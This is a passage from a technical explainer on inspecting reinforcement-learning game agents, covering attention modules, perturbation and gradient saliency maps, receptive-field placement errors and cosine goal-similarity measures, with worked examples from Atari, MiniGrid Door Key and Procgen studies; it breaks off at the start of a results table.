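# Attention maps and goal-similarity measures for inspecting game-playing agents

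## What is measured: attention, goals and progress in a game-playing agent

An attention map is a picture showing which parts of the screen, or which earlier frames, a game-playing agent draws information from. A goal-similarity measure is a number for how close the agent's current situation is to its goal. Researchers use both to inspect agents, which are programs that receive observations from a game and choose actions. Agents usually choose using a neural network, whose millions of numbers mean little to a human reader. Most agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives numerical rewards and changes its network to collect more of them.

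### A maze with a key, a door and an exit

A small maze is enough to define the terms in this section. A wall splits a grid into two rooms. The agent starts in one room, where a key lies on the floor. The exit is in the other, and the only way through is a locked door. The Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, a documentation page for the MiniGrid collection of grid games, describes a standard version of this task, and the details below mostly follow it.

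The state is the complete situation, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key and the exit are, and whether the door is locked. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent. In Door Key, this is a window of 7 by 7 squares, with three numbers per square for the type of object, its colour and, for a door, whether it is open, closed or locked. One observation can fit many states. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image of a door, which could come from many places in a maze, each requiring a different action. Designers therefore give many agents a memory. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the two usual ways to do this. One is to use a recurrent network, which carries a hidden vector from step to step, and the other is to use a stack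 of the last few frames as input. An agent with memory may be responding to something that is no longer on the screen.

An action is a single move, such as turning left, stepping forward, picking up an object or toggling the door. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action based on what the agent observes. When the key is directly ahead, a well-trained policy might give "pick up" a probability of 0.95 and spread the remaining 0.05 over the other actions.

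The reward is a number that the game returns after each action. In Door Key, the agent receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / maximum steps) when it reaches the exit, and 0 if it fails. With a limit of 100 steps, the reward is 0.82 for reaching the exit at step 20 and 0.64 for reaching it at step 40. The agent receives no reward for picking up the key or unlocking the door, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a variant that narrows the window to 5 by 5 squares and lets the agent observe whether it holds the key, but the only reward is still at the exit.

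Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a final reward of 1, an agent that needs 15 steps gets a return of $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and one that needs 17 gets 0.84. Discounting favours the shorter route even when the reward does not depend on time. The value of a state is the average return from that state if the agent keeps following its policy. Many agents compute a prediction of this value, called the value estimate, alongside the policy. In Murphy's example, a good estimate would rise from 0.86 fifteen steps before the reward to 0.99 one step before it.

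### Goal states, and agents that receive a goal

A goal state is a state in which the task counts as done. The maze has several, because the agent can stand on the exit facing any of four directions. Holding the key and opening the door are stages on the way, and a measure of closeness to the goal has to count them as progress. Temporal distance is the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. The agent's temporal distance to the goal shrinks as it goes to fetch the key, even when it is walking away from the exit.

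A goal-conditioned agent takes the goal as part of its input. Its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ given goal $g$. In the simplest set-up that Murphy describes, the reward is 1 when the state equals $g$ and 0 otherwise. After training on enough goals, the same agent can head for the key, the door or a particular corner, depending on $g$. An agent with only a reward has the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$. The reward shaped its network during training, but its input does not specify which state to reach.

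Door Key looks like a borderline case. Its observations include the text "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", but this text is the same in every episode. It therefore cannot direct the agent to different goals, and an inspector should treat the agent as having only a reward.

A goal-conditioned agent's intended goal is recorded, so an inspector can change it and check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. With a reward-only agent, the inspector has to propose a goal, which may be wrong.

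### Attention: queries, keys and values

An attention module is a part of a network that takes in many vectors, say one for each square of the maze, and outputs a weighted sum of their contents. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard formulation for machine translation. For each square, the network computes a key vector, which is used for matching, and a value vector, which holds the content to pass on. These terms are unrelated to the key on the maze floor and the agent's value estimate. The module matches the key vectors against a query vector, which encodes what to look for at that moment.

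With query $q$, key vectors $k_i$ of $d$ numbers each and value vectors $v_i$, the computation runs in three steps:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The score $s_i$ is high where the key vector points the same way as the query. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the square with the door scores 2, the square with the key scores 1 and a bare floor square scores 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The content of the door square then makes up about two thirds of what the module passes on.

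Two properties of the softmax affect how to read an attention map. The weights must add up to 1, so some square always receives weight, even on a frame where no square holds anything useful. The weights also depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Larger differences concentrate the weight on the highest-scoring square, and scores of 4, 2 and 0 give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The formula divides by $\sqrt{d}$ to limit this effect. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division they would make the softmax so sharp that training would hardly change it.

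A network can compute several sets of attention weights in parallel, each from its own query. Each set is called an attention head. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent for Atari games with a four-head attention module. The agent's memory of the previous step produces the queries, and each head's weights, drawn over the game screen, form an attention map. In transformer agents, which stack many attention layers, the weights can also cover past frames.

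### Attention weights and saliency maps

An attention map shows weights that the network uses to compute its decision. A saliency map is calculated separately from a trained network, with or without an attention module, to show how much each part of the input affects the output. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort saliency methods into three families. Gradient methods compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods alter a patch of the image and measure how the output changes. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant.

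Perturbation saliency is the easiest to calculate by hand. Mott and colleagues blur the image $X$ around one point to get $X'$ and compute the saliency of that point as $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(X') - \pi(X)\rVert^2$, half the sum of the squared changes in the action probabilities. Suppose the maze agent gives its three most likely moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and blurring the key changes these to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The key's saliency is ½ × (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.12. If blurring a stretch of wall shifts the first two probabilities by 0.01 each, the wall's saliency is 0.0001.

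The two kinds of map can disagree. A square may receive a large weight even though later layers do not use its content. A square with a small weight may still affect the output, because earlier layers may have mixed its information into the vectors of neighbouring squares before the module computes its weights. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue against attention as an explanation of language models mainly because attention weights describe one point in the computation, whereas saliency methods typically cover the whole path from input to output. They see no good reason to prefer attention if the aim is to learn which inputs mattered.

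Mott and colleagues, by contrast, argue that their agent's design gives more assurance that attended regions cause the actions, because information from the image reaches the policy only through the attention module's weighted sums. They also point out that saliency cannot reveal decisions that depend on something absent from the frame. On Ms. Pac-Man, their saliency map matched the attention map well, and one head mainly affected the policy while another mainly affected the value estimate. These results are good evidence for their argument in this architecture, but the objection about mixing remains. Convolutional layers come before the module, so the features at one location can include information from its surroundings.

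The literature does not consistently distinguish "attention maps" from "saliency maps". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) groups 15 works based on attention modules, 10 on perturbation and 7 on gradients under "saliency maps", and notes that "attention map" can be another name for the same thing. Beylier and colleagues refer to an agent's "attention" throughout, but they measure saliency. Anyone judging an inspection needs to know whether the map shows attention or saliency before interpreting it.

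### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing a current state with a goal state requires representing both in the same form. Raw pixels work badly for this because the picture of the maze hardly changes when the door goes from locked to unlocked, though the agent's prospects change a great deal. The usual solution is an embedding, a vector that a network computes to represent a state or a goal. Echchahed and Castro write that in a good embedding, states whose vectors are close together should be similar in ways that matter for the task, and the similarity should fade as the distance grows.

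Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two such vectors $a$ and $b$. It is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. In an invented embedding with only two numbers, the goal state is (4, 3) and the agent starts at (0, 5). The dot product is 4 × 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. After the door opens, the state is (3, 4), the dot product is 24, and the similarity rises to 0.96. A state at (8, 6) would score 1 without being the goal state, because cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

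The state and the goal can be different kinds of data. Murphy's example compares an image of the state with a sentence describing the goal, using a model that embeds images and text in one space. In every case, the similarity score is only as reliable as the embedding. If a network has learned to encode the colour of the walls, two states will have similar embeddings when their walls match.

### What the score leaves out

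An inspection aims to find out what the agent is tracking and whether it is getting nearer its goal. The game score is a poor guide to either. In the maze, for example, it doesn't reflect partial progress. An agent that fetches the key, opens the door and runs out of time one square short of the exit scores 0, the same as an agent that spins on the spot.

For the first question there is direct evidence from Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Beylier and colleagues trained agents there with four standard learning algorithms and measured what share of saliency fell on each object. Three of the algorithms, A2C, PPO and QR-DQN, ended at similar scores of around 400. Yet the bricks drew about 60% of the saliency in QR-DQN agents and about 20% in the other two. Then the researchers changed the colour of the bricks. QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their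 reward at points during training, while A2C and PPO agents played on much as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents relied on, had no measurable effect. (The fourth algorithm, DQN, also concentrated on the bricks and also collapsed, but its scores were lower to begin with, so QR-DQN makes the cleaner comparison.)

Scores from the training game are also a poor guide to behaviour in a changed version of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered 15 Atari games, mostly in ways that make them easier, such as stopping all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. Human players improved on 13 of the 15. IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance on 10, and the other agents did worse.

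Their discussion of Pong, a simple table-tennis game, also shows how maps can mislead. The computer opponent moves its paddle according to the height of the ball, and the agents had learned to read the ball's height off the opponent's paddle. The agents performed worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. Saliency maps of these agents highlight the ball and both paddles, which is accurate but incomplete, and a viewer would have wrongly taken this as evidence of sound play.

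The maze allows the same kind of mistake about goals. If every training maze has its exit in the bottom right corner, an agent that heads for the exit and one that heads for that corner get the same score. Their scores differ only in a maze with the exit elsewhere. *HackAtari* (2024) connects such shortcuts with goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one it was trained for.

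### The order of work

Maps invite storytelling. Beylier and colleagues cite an earlier review by Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers had tested only 7% of the claims they based on saliency maps by experiment. Their own remedy is to turn maps into numbers, compare them across controlled conditions and over the course of training, tie them to measured behaviour and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods. Extended to goals, the same discipline gives an order of work:

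1. Obtain the maps. Read out the weights if the network has an attention module, and compute saliency maps if it has none, or as a cross-check.
2. Summarise them over many frames as an attention profile, the share that falls on each named object. In the maze these would be the key, the door, the exit and the walls.
3. Test the profile by intervention. If the agent seems to rely on the key, move the key or hide it and see whether the agent's path changes as predicted.
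4. Choose a goal measure: a goal state, a way to represent it, and a similarity or distance.
5. Check the measure on episodes whose course is already known. It should register progress when the agent fetches the key, even though the agent is walking away from the exit.
6. Combine the two in levels that pull the candidate goals apart, for instance with the exit in one corner and the old exit position in another. This comes last because an untested map and an unchecked measure can agree with each other by accident.

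## Obtaining a spatial attention map from a convolutional agent

Most agents that play from pixels process the screen with a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and produces a coarse grid of feature vectors. A developer can build an attention module into the network before training and read out the attention weights afterward. If the agent has no attention module, an inspector can compute a saliency map from outside the network.

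### Building a module in or measuring from outside

The choice between an attention module and a saliency map depends mostly on whether the agent already exists. Adding an attention module changes the network, so it means training a new agent, which may rely on different cues. The Breakout agents of Beylier and colleagues had similar scores but very different saliency, so similar scores do not show that two agents work the same way. Judging an existing agent therefore requires a saliency map. Perturbation methods use only the agent's inputs and outputs, which is their main advantage according to *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021).

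A developer who is still designing the agent has good reason to build in the attention module, because every ordinary pass through the network then produces a map, while a perturbation map takes hundreds of passes per frame. However, adding a module can lower the agent's score. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added a small module to the standard Atari network and trained five agents on each of six games. The module made the network about 9% larger and lowered scores little or not at all. Agents with it averaged 624 points in Breakout against 618 without, 5,421 against 4,874 in Ms. Pac-Man, and 6,634 against 6,949 in Beam Rider. Agents with two earlier module designs, trained the same way, scored only 701 and 583 points in Beam Rider, so the module's design matters a great deal.

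Those details also limit what a map can show. For example, *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) describes a module that rescales the feature grid with a single Gaussian window, defined by five numbers for its position and shape. The resulting map is always one smooth ellipse, so it cannot mark two distant objects without also covering the space between them.

### The attention agent of Mott and colleagues, step by step

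The agent Mott and colleagues introduced in 2019 is old for the field, but its design clearly illustrates the case for built-in attention, and they tested its attention maps as well as displaying them. A separate team reimplemented the agent for the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility challenge and published the code.

The agent receives a colour frame $X(t)$ of 210 by 160 pixels. Convolutional layers reduce it to a grid of 27 by 20 cells. (The main text mentions three such layers, the appendix lists the sizes of two.) A convolutional LSTM follows, which is a recurrent layer that keeps a memory for every cell and mixes it with the memories of neighbouring cells. Together these layers form the vision core:

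$$O(t),\; s_{\text{vis}}(t) = \text{vis}\big(X(t),\, s_{\text{vis}}(t-1)\big)$$

The output $O$ has 128 numbers per cell. The network uses 8 of them as the cell's key vector and the other 120 as its value vector.

To both vectors it appends the same 64 fixed numbers, the spatial basis, which encode where the cell lies. Each number is a product of two waves, one running down the screen and one across it. For cell $(i,j)$ on a grid of height $h$ and width $w$, a typical entry is

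$$S_{ij} = \cos\frac{\pi u i}{h} \cdot \cos\frac{\pi v j}{w}$$

where $u$ and $v$ set how fast each wave oscillates. With the basis attached, a key vector has 72 numbers and a value vector 184.

The queries come from a second LSTM, which also produces the agent's decisions. A small network turns this LSTM's state from the previous step into four queries of 72 numbers, one per attention head. The current frame has no influence on the queries, and for this reason Mott and colleagues describe the attention as "top-down". For head $n$ with query $q^n$, the module then runs the attention computation of Vaswani and colleagues over all 540 cells, without the division by $\sqrt d$:

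$$\tilde A^n_{ij} = \sum_l q^n_l K_{ijl}, \qquad A^n_{ij} = \frac{\exp \tilde A^n_{ij}}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp \tilde A^n_{i'j'}}, \qquad a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

Here $\tilde A^n$ holds the scores, $A^n$ the weights that make up the head's attention map, and $a^n$ the weighted sum that the head outputs, called its "answer". The decision LSTM takes the four answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward as input, and its output yields the policy and the value estimate.

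The sum over cells is a severe bottleneck. The grid holds 540 × 120 = 64,800 numbers about the screen's content before the sum, but only four answers of 184 numbers each, 736 in all, remain after it, and the decision uses nothing else from the current frame. Suppose one value channel is 1 in the cell with a ghost and 0 everywhere else. If a head spreads its weight evenly, its answer contains 1/540, or about 0.002, in that channel, plus an average of all 540 position codes, which is useless for locating the ghost. If the head puts 0.9 of its weight on the ghost's cell, its answer contains 0.9 in that channel and mostly that cell's position code. An agent that needs to locate the ghost does better with the concentrated map, so training favours weights that a person can read.

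The argument has two limits. First, Mott and colleagues found that some heads stay diffuse, and they note that a diffuse head can still deliver usable information if different contents occupy different channels. Its map is then a poor guide to what it delivers. Second, the convolutional LSTM mixes neighbouring cells at every step, so the content of a bright cell may concern something that was a few cells away a few frames earlier.

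### Scanning, trip-wires, "what" and "where"

In most Atari games, the heads focused on the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the score display. The score helps the agent estimate value, but not control the character.

Some attention patterns recurred across games. In the top-down mazes of Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention ran along the corridors leading away from the player's character, and when it met a ghost, the agent took or produced another path. Mott and colleagues interpret this as scanning possible future routes. In games with balls or bullets, they describe "trip-wires", spots of attention at some distance from the player. In Space Invaders, one moved with the ship on each side, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way. In Breakout, attention first spread around the ball, then narrowed to a spot on its path. Once the ball crossed that spot, the paddle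 moved toward it.

The spatial basis allows a finer analysis, because each cell's score is the sum of a content part and a position part:

$$\tilde A_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{h} q_h K_{ijh}}_{\text{what}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h} q'_h S_{ijh}}_{\text{where}}$$

Here $q$ is the part of the query that is multiplied with the content channels, and $q'$ is the part multiplied with the spatial basis. A head that responds to ghosts anywhere on the screen should have a large "what" part, while a head that attends to a fixed place should have a large "where" part. Mott and colleagues coloured each cell red or blue according to which part was larger. They capped the difference at log 10, where one part contributes ten times as much to the weight as the other. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon with a mixed query and switched to "what" once it was tracking a car. Another was mostly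 "where" and covered the road just ahead of the player. A third followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content.

The red and blue maps are computed from the weights, but "planning" and "trip-wire" are interpretations of videos. The trip-wire interpretation is easy to test. If it is right, pasting a bullet onto the wire will make the ship dodge, and pasting the same bullet elsewhere will not.

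### Scores and checks

Mott and colleagues compared scores on 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player 100%. The attention agent had a median of 407% and a mean of 1,649%. A deeper feedforward network without attention or memory had 285% and 1,480%, and the same network with an LSTM had 45% and 1,222%. The networks differ in more than the attention module, so the comparison doesn't isolate the module's effect, but it shows that a readable agent can score as well as the others on average. Results varied widely between games. The attention agent scored more than twice as high as the feedforward network in Ms. Pac-Man (443% against 196%), but only 12% in Chopper Command, where the feedforward network scored 5,885%.

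A second comparison changed only the source of the queries. One variant used fixed queries, learned in training and independent of the agent's memory. Another had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key vector. Over seven games, the original's median score was 541%, and each variant's was about 275%. Mott and colleagues report large drops in six games, though their table shows a tie in Enduro, where all three agents scored about 275%. In Seaquest, the fixed-query agent did better, scoring 1,436% against the original's 28%. They attribute this to the very regular pattern of enemies in Seaquest, which leaves little need for decisions that build on each other. That may be right, but the original design reached 547% on Seaquest in the 57-game comparison, so its score there clearly varies a lot between training runs.

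They also tested whether the maps matter for behaviour. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish, they pasted a picture of a fish into the video feed at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it, fired and turned away. Because the fish existed only in the video feed, it could not be killed, and the agent turned back and fired again. This rules out that the agent was replaying a memorised sequence. The test is weaker evidence about the attention module, since an agent without one might also have shot at the fish.

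The other test concerns the dark parts of the map. On each frame Mott and colleagues set every weight below a fraction $t$ of the head's largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the agent play on:

$$\tilde{\mathcal A}_{ij}(t) = \begin{cases} A_{ij} & \text{if } A_{ij} \ge t \cdot \max A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathcal A_{ij}(t) = \frac{\tilde{\mathcal A}_{ij}(t)}{\sum_{i',j'} \tilde{\mathcal A}_{i'j'}(t)}$$

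With $t = 0.1$ and 15 runs per setting, the agent kept 88% of its score in Breakout (± 11 points), 89% in Ms. Pac-Man (± 13), 98% in Space Invaders (± 12) and 116% in Seaquest (± 29). The paper concludes that performance does not degrade. The error margins are wide enough that a loss of a tenth in Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man remains quite possible, but a large loss is not. A viewer of these maps can therefore ignore cells below a tenth of the maximum without missing much. Anyone who publishes built-in attention maps could easily run this test. It does not show that the agent needs every bright cell, because it never removes any bright cells.

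### Saliency maps for agents without a module

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced the blurring method that Mott and colleagues later used as a cross-check. For a frame $I_t$ and a spot $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t + M_{ij} \odot B_t$$

$B_t$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is close to 1 at the spot and fades to 0 within a few pixels, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The result is the original frame blurred at one spot. Greydanus and colleagues preferred this to a grey square because a square adds a new edge and colour, and the agent may react to those.

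As in the version that Mott and colleagues adopted, the saliency of the spot is half the squared change in the output, once for the policy and once for the value estimate:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12 \lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac12 \lVert V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

$I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to the current one, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with a smudge in the last frame. Greydanus and colleagues placed a smudge at every fifth pixel, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 smudged copies of each 80 by 80 frame. They used the same passes through the network for both maps, then enlarged the maps to the size of the screen and added them to the picture, in blue for the policy and red for the value estimate.

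The agents in these experiments had a recurrent memory, and the smudge affects only the current frame. An object that the agent remembers well can therefore have low saliency even if the agent depends on it. This affects one of the best-known findings of Greydanus and colleagues. As the ball approached in Pong, their agent's saliency lay almost entirely on its own paddle, with very little on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability and did not need to follow the ball closely. An agent that had already stored the ball's position and speed would produce the same map. (For a recurrent agent, the inspector must also play the episode up to the frame in question, so that the memory is realistic. Mott and colleagues let theirs run for more than 200 frames first.)

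Greydanus and colleagues tested saliency maps in an experiment with a known right answer. They trained agents to imitate a strong agent and added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the move the strong agent would make. Control agents received random hints, so they had to use the game itself. Both groups played at or above human level and looked the same in play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps clearly differed between the groups and showed that the first group relied on the hints. Among 31 students who watched both kinds of Breakout agent, 36% picked the control agent as the more robust when they had only the video, and 58% when they also had the maps.

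#### Which output, and which disturbance

The formula uses $\pi_u$, the scores before the final softmax, because they gave sharper maps. However, a change in these scores can produce high saliency without affecting the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent has three actions with scores 2, 1 and 0. A smudge that raises them to 3, 2 and 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, yet its saliency is ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. A smudge that lowers only the first score from 2 to 1 cuts the probability of that action from 0.67 to 0.42, but its saliency is only 0.5. Mott and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing probabilities.

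Huber and colleagues found evidence of this kind of insensitivity. They tested five perturbation methods in four Atari games on agents trained with DQN, which estimates the return for each action. Replacing the trained weights of the output layer with random ones should change a faithful map a lot, but the maps from the blur method changed rather little. When they altered the formula to measure only the chosen action, the maps depended far more on the trained weights. Replacing the blur with black circles had almost no such effect, so the insensitivity came from the formula rather than the blurring.

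They also checked whether the pixels that a map marks as important influence the agent. Starting from a fully disturbed screen, they uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, 84 at a time, and measured how quickly the agent's original output came back. No method did consistently well. In Ms. Pac-Man, covering patches with black gave the best map for the estimated return when the test screen was also black, scoring 3.08, against 0.53 for a random map. When the test screen was covered with random noise instead, the same method scored 0.54, against 0.85 for the random map. The result thus depends on the choice of disturbance, and a map made with black patches shows the agent's sensitivity to black patches.

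The map also depends on which of the agent's outputs is measured. SARFA, a method that counts only changes specific to the chosen action, was the best at finding what made the agent prefer one move to another. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues examined marked the game's score display, while all the other methods regularly did. This fits Mott's agents, in which the score is relevant to value but not to steering. An inspector should measure the chosen action to learn why the agent made a move, and the value estimate to learn how well it expects to do. A published map is hard to interpret without a description of the output measured and the disturbance used.

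### From grid to screen

Built-in attention produces one weight per cell. The usual way to display a head's weights is to arrange them as a small image, enlarge it to the size of the screen by interpolation, and overlay it on the game frame so that attended areas appear bright. In Mott's agent, each cell then covers about 8 by 8 pixels. Blur maps also need enlarging, but each of their points corresponds to a known spot on the screen, so they avoid most of the problems that follow.

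A cell's content comes from a larger area than the square that represents it. This area is the cell's receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width for a stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has filters $k_l$ pixels wide and moves them $s_l$ pixels at a time (the stride):

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The appendix of Mott and colleagues' paper lists 8-pixel filters with stride 4, followed by 4-pixel filters with stride 2. These give each cell a receptive field 1 + 7 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels wide. The recurrent layer's 3-cell filters add 2 × 8 pixels, for a total of 36. Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so a single point on the screen lies in the receptive fields of about twenty cells. Training determines which of these cells carries the information about an object at that point, and it need not be the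 cell directly over the object.

Enlargement can add an error of its own, because stretching the grid to fit the screen may move cells away from the areas they represent. Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, give a formula for the horizontal displacement between a pixel and its place on the enlarged map:

$$D_x = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l_x\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

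In this formula $m$ is the number of the cell, counted from 0, $L$ the width of the window that it draws on, $S$ the stride, $W$ the width of the screen and $l_x$ the pixel's position within the window. The standard Atari network turns an 84-pixel screen into 7 columns, and its three layers together act like one window with $L = 36$ and $S = 8$. For the centre of each window, $l_x = 18$, the formula reduces to $12 - 4m$:

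| Column | Centre on the enlarged map (pixels) | Centre of the area it draws on (pixels) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 1 | 18 | 26 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 34 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 50 | −4 |
| 5 | 66 | 58 | −8 |
| 6 | 78 | 66 | −12 |

The map is accurate in the middle of the screen, but near the edges it places highlights too far out, by up to a seventh of the screen. Some networks add padding (blank pixels around the image), which changes the size of this error and can remove most of it.

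Yang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, used this network, with one pixel of padding, for their region-sensitive Rainbow, a version of the Rainbow agent with built-in attention. Their module computes two sets of weights over the 7 by 7 grid and multiplies the features by them, but does not sum over cells, so the bottleneck is much weaker than in Mott's agent. They call plain enlargement "highly inaccurate" and use gradients instead. For each set of weights, they take the cell with the largest score, compute how that score responds to each pixel, and uncover every pixel with a non-zero response. The highlight, which they call a gaze, falls in the right place but is large, because a field of 36 by 36 pixels is 18% of the screen.

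In Enduro, one gaze stayed on the player's car while the other moved between cars further up the road. After the agent had passed enough cars for the day, both gazes moved to the flags that signal success, and the agent stopped driving. Shortly before the next race, one gaze moved to the mountains and the sky, whose colours change at dawn, and the agent accelerated. In fog, the gaze wandered off the road, and the agent sometimes hit other cars. These accounts fit the behaviour well, but each gaze is so wide that it usually contains several things, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot pick out single objects. Their agent beat their own copy of Rainbow in seven of eight games and tied in Pong, so the module did not harm the score. The largest relative gain, 19,670 points against 3,001 in Space Invaders, is mostly due to the copy's low score, since the original Rainbow had scored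 18,789.

Nikulin and colleagues chose a middle way. They draw the whole receptive field of each cell, with a brightness proportional to its weight, and let the fields add up where they overlap. This puts the highlight in the right place at the cost of some blur. They also designed a network with smaller receptive fields, which gave much sharper maps and lower scores. (Their weights do not add up to 1, because normalising them hurt performance in most games. Brightness can therefore vary from frame to frame in total as well as in distribution.)

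Pham and Cangelosi remove the overlap. In their Interpretable Feature Extractor, the first layers use filters whose stride equals their width, so every pixel belongs to exactly one cell. With $S = L$ the formula above gives zero displacement everywhere. A softmax over the cells produces a single attention map, the network multiplies the features by it, and ordinary overlapping layers then process the result. Trained on 57 Atari games for 50 million frames each, the full design had a mean score of 944% of human level and a median of 157%. A version with overlapping filters throughout had 955% and 146%, so accurate placement barely affected performance. The later layers turn out to be important for learning, since a version without them had 896% and 134%. (The published table has the headings for mean and median swapped, almost certainly by mistake, since a few very high scores usually pull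 the Atari mean far above the median.)

The evidence that the maps are better is less firm. Pham and Cangelosi compared overlays by eye and did not measure displacement. In Space Invaders, one head of Mott's agent highlighted a spot above and to the left of the enemies, and another highlighted a spot below and to the left. In River Raid, several highlights surrounded one fuel tank. An error from enlargement would be the same for every head, so shifts in different directions suggest that the overlapping fields are the cause. The two also consider Mott's maps hard to understand in games such as Boxing, where that agent plays well, and their own maps clear in all 57 games. Clarity to a human viewer does not establish that a map is faithful to the agent, since a diffuse map may accurately show a diffuse computation. Pham and Cangelosi's maps also blurred when an agent got stuck doing nothing,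 and they had to repeat the training on Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

When filters overlap, an inspector can still calculate the true centre of each cell's receptive field and draw the cell's weight there. This removes the error from stretching the map but not the uncertainty from overlap, so a highlight within one field's width of an object may well belong to that object. A developer can avoid both problems by applying attention to patches of the raw image before any other layer, an option Echchahed and Castro describe in their survey.

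### Maps in levels the agent has not seen

All of these maps come from games that the agents had trained on. An attention module is learned, so it may pick out the wrong things on a new level. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* using Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. They trained each agent on 200 levels and tested it on 100 others.

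Their starting point was an agent in which every cell of the feature grid can draw on every other cell over several attention layers. One common way to make such an agent ignore distractions is input masking, where an extra network examines the whole screen and dims the pixels it considers irrelevant. Horsch and colleagues object that nothing ensures that this extra network works on unfamiliar screens. They instead put the mask on the connections between cells. For each pair of cells $i$ and $j$ in layer $l$, the network computes a probability from those two cells alone and draws a 0 or a 1:

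$$M^l_{ij} \sim \text{Bern}\big(\sigma\big((Q^l_m K^{l\top}_m)_{ij} + \beta\big)\big)$$

$Q_m$ and $K_m$ are queries and keys used only for masking, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how many connections are open at the start. A 0 closes the connection. Information could still take a detour through a third cell in a later layer, so the method counts all open paths from the input to the output, $|A^{\text{out}}|$, and penalises any departure from a target share $\alpha$ of the maximum possible number $\mu$:

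$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb E\Big[\big(\alpha - \tfrac{1}{\mu}|A^{\text{out}}|\big)^2\Big]$$

In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.05, which leaves one path in twenty open. The table gives the average returns over ten training runs in two games chosen for their contrast. In Dodgeball the agent can mostly react to its surroundings, whereas in Maze it needs nearly the whole image.

| Agent | Dodgeball, training levels | Dodgeball, new levels | Maze, training levels | Maze, new levels |
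|---|---|---|---|---|
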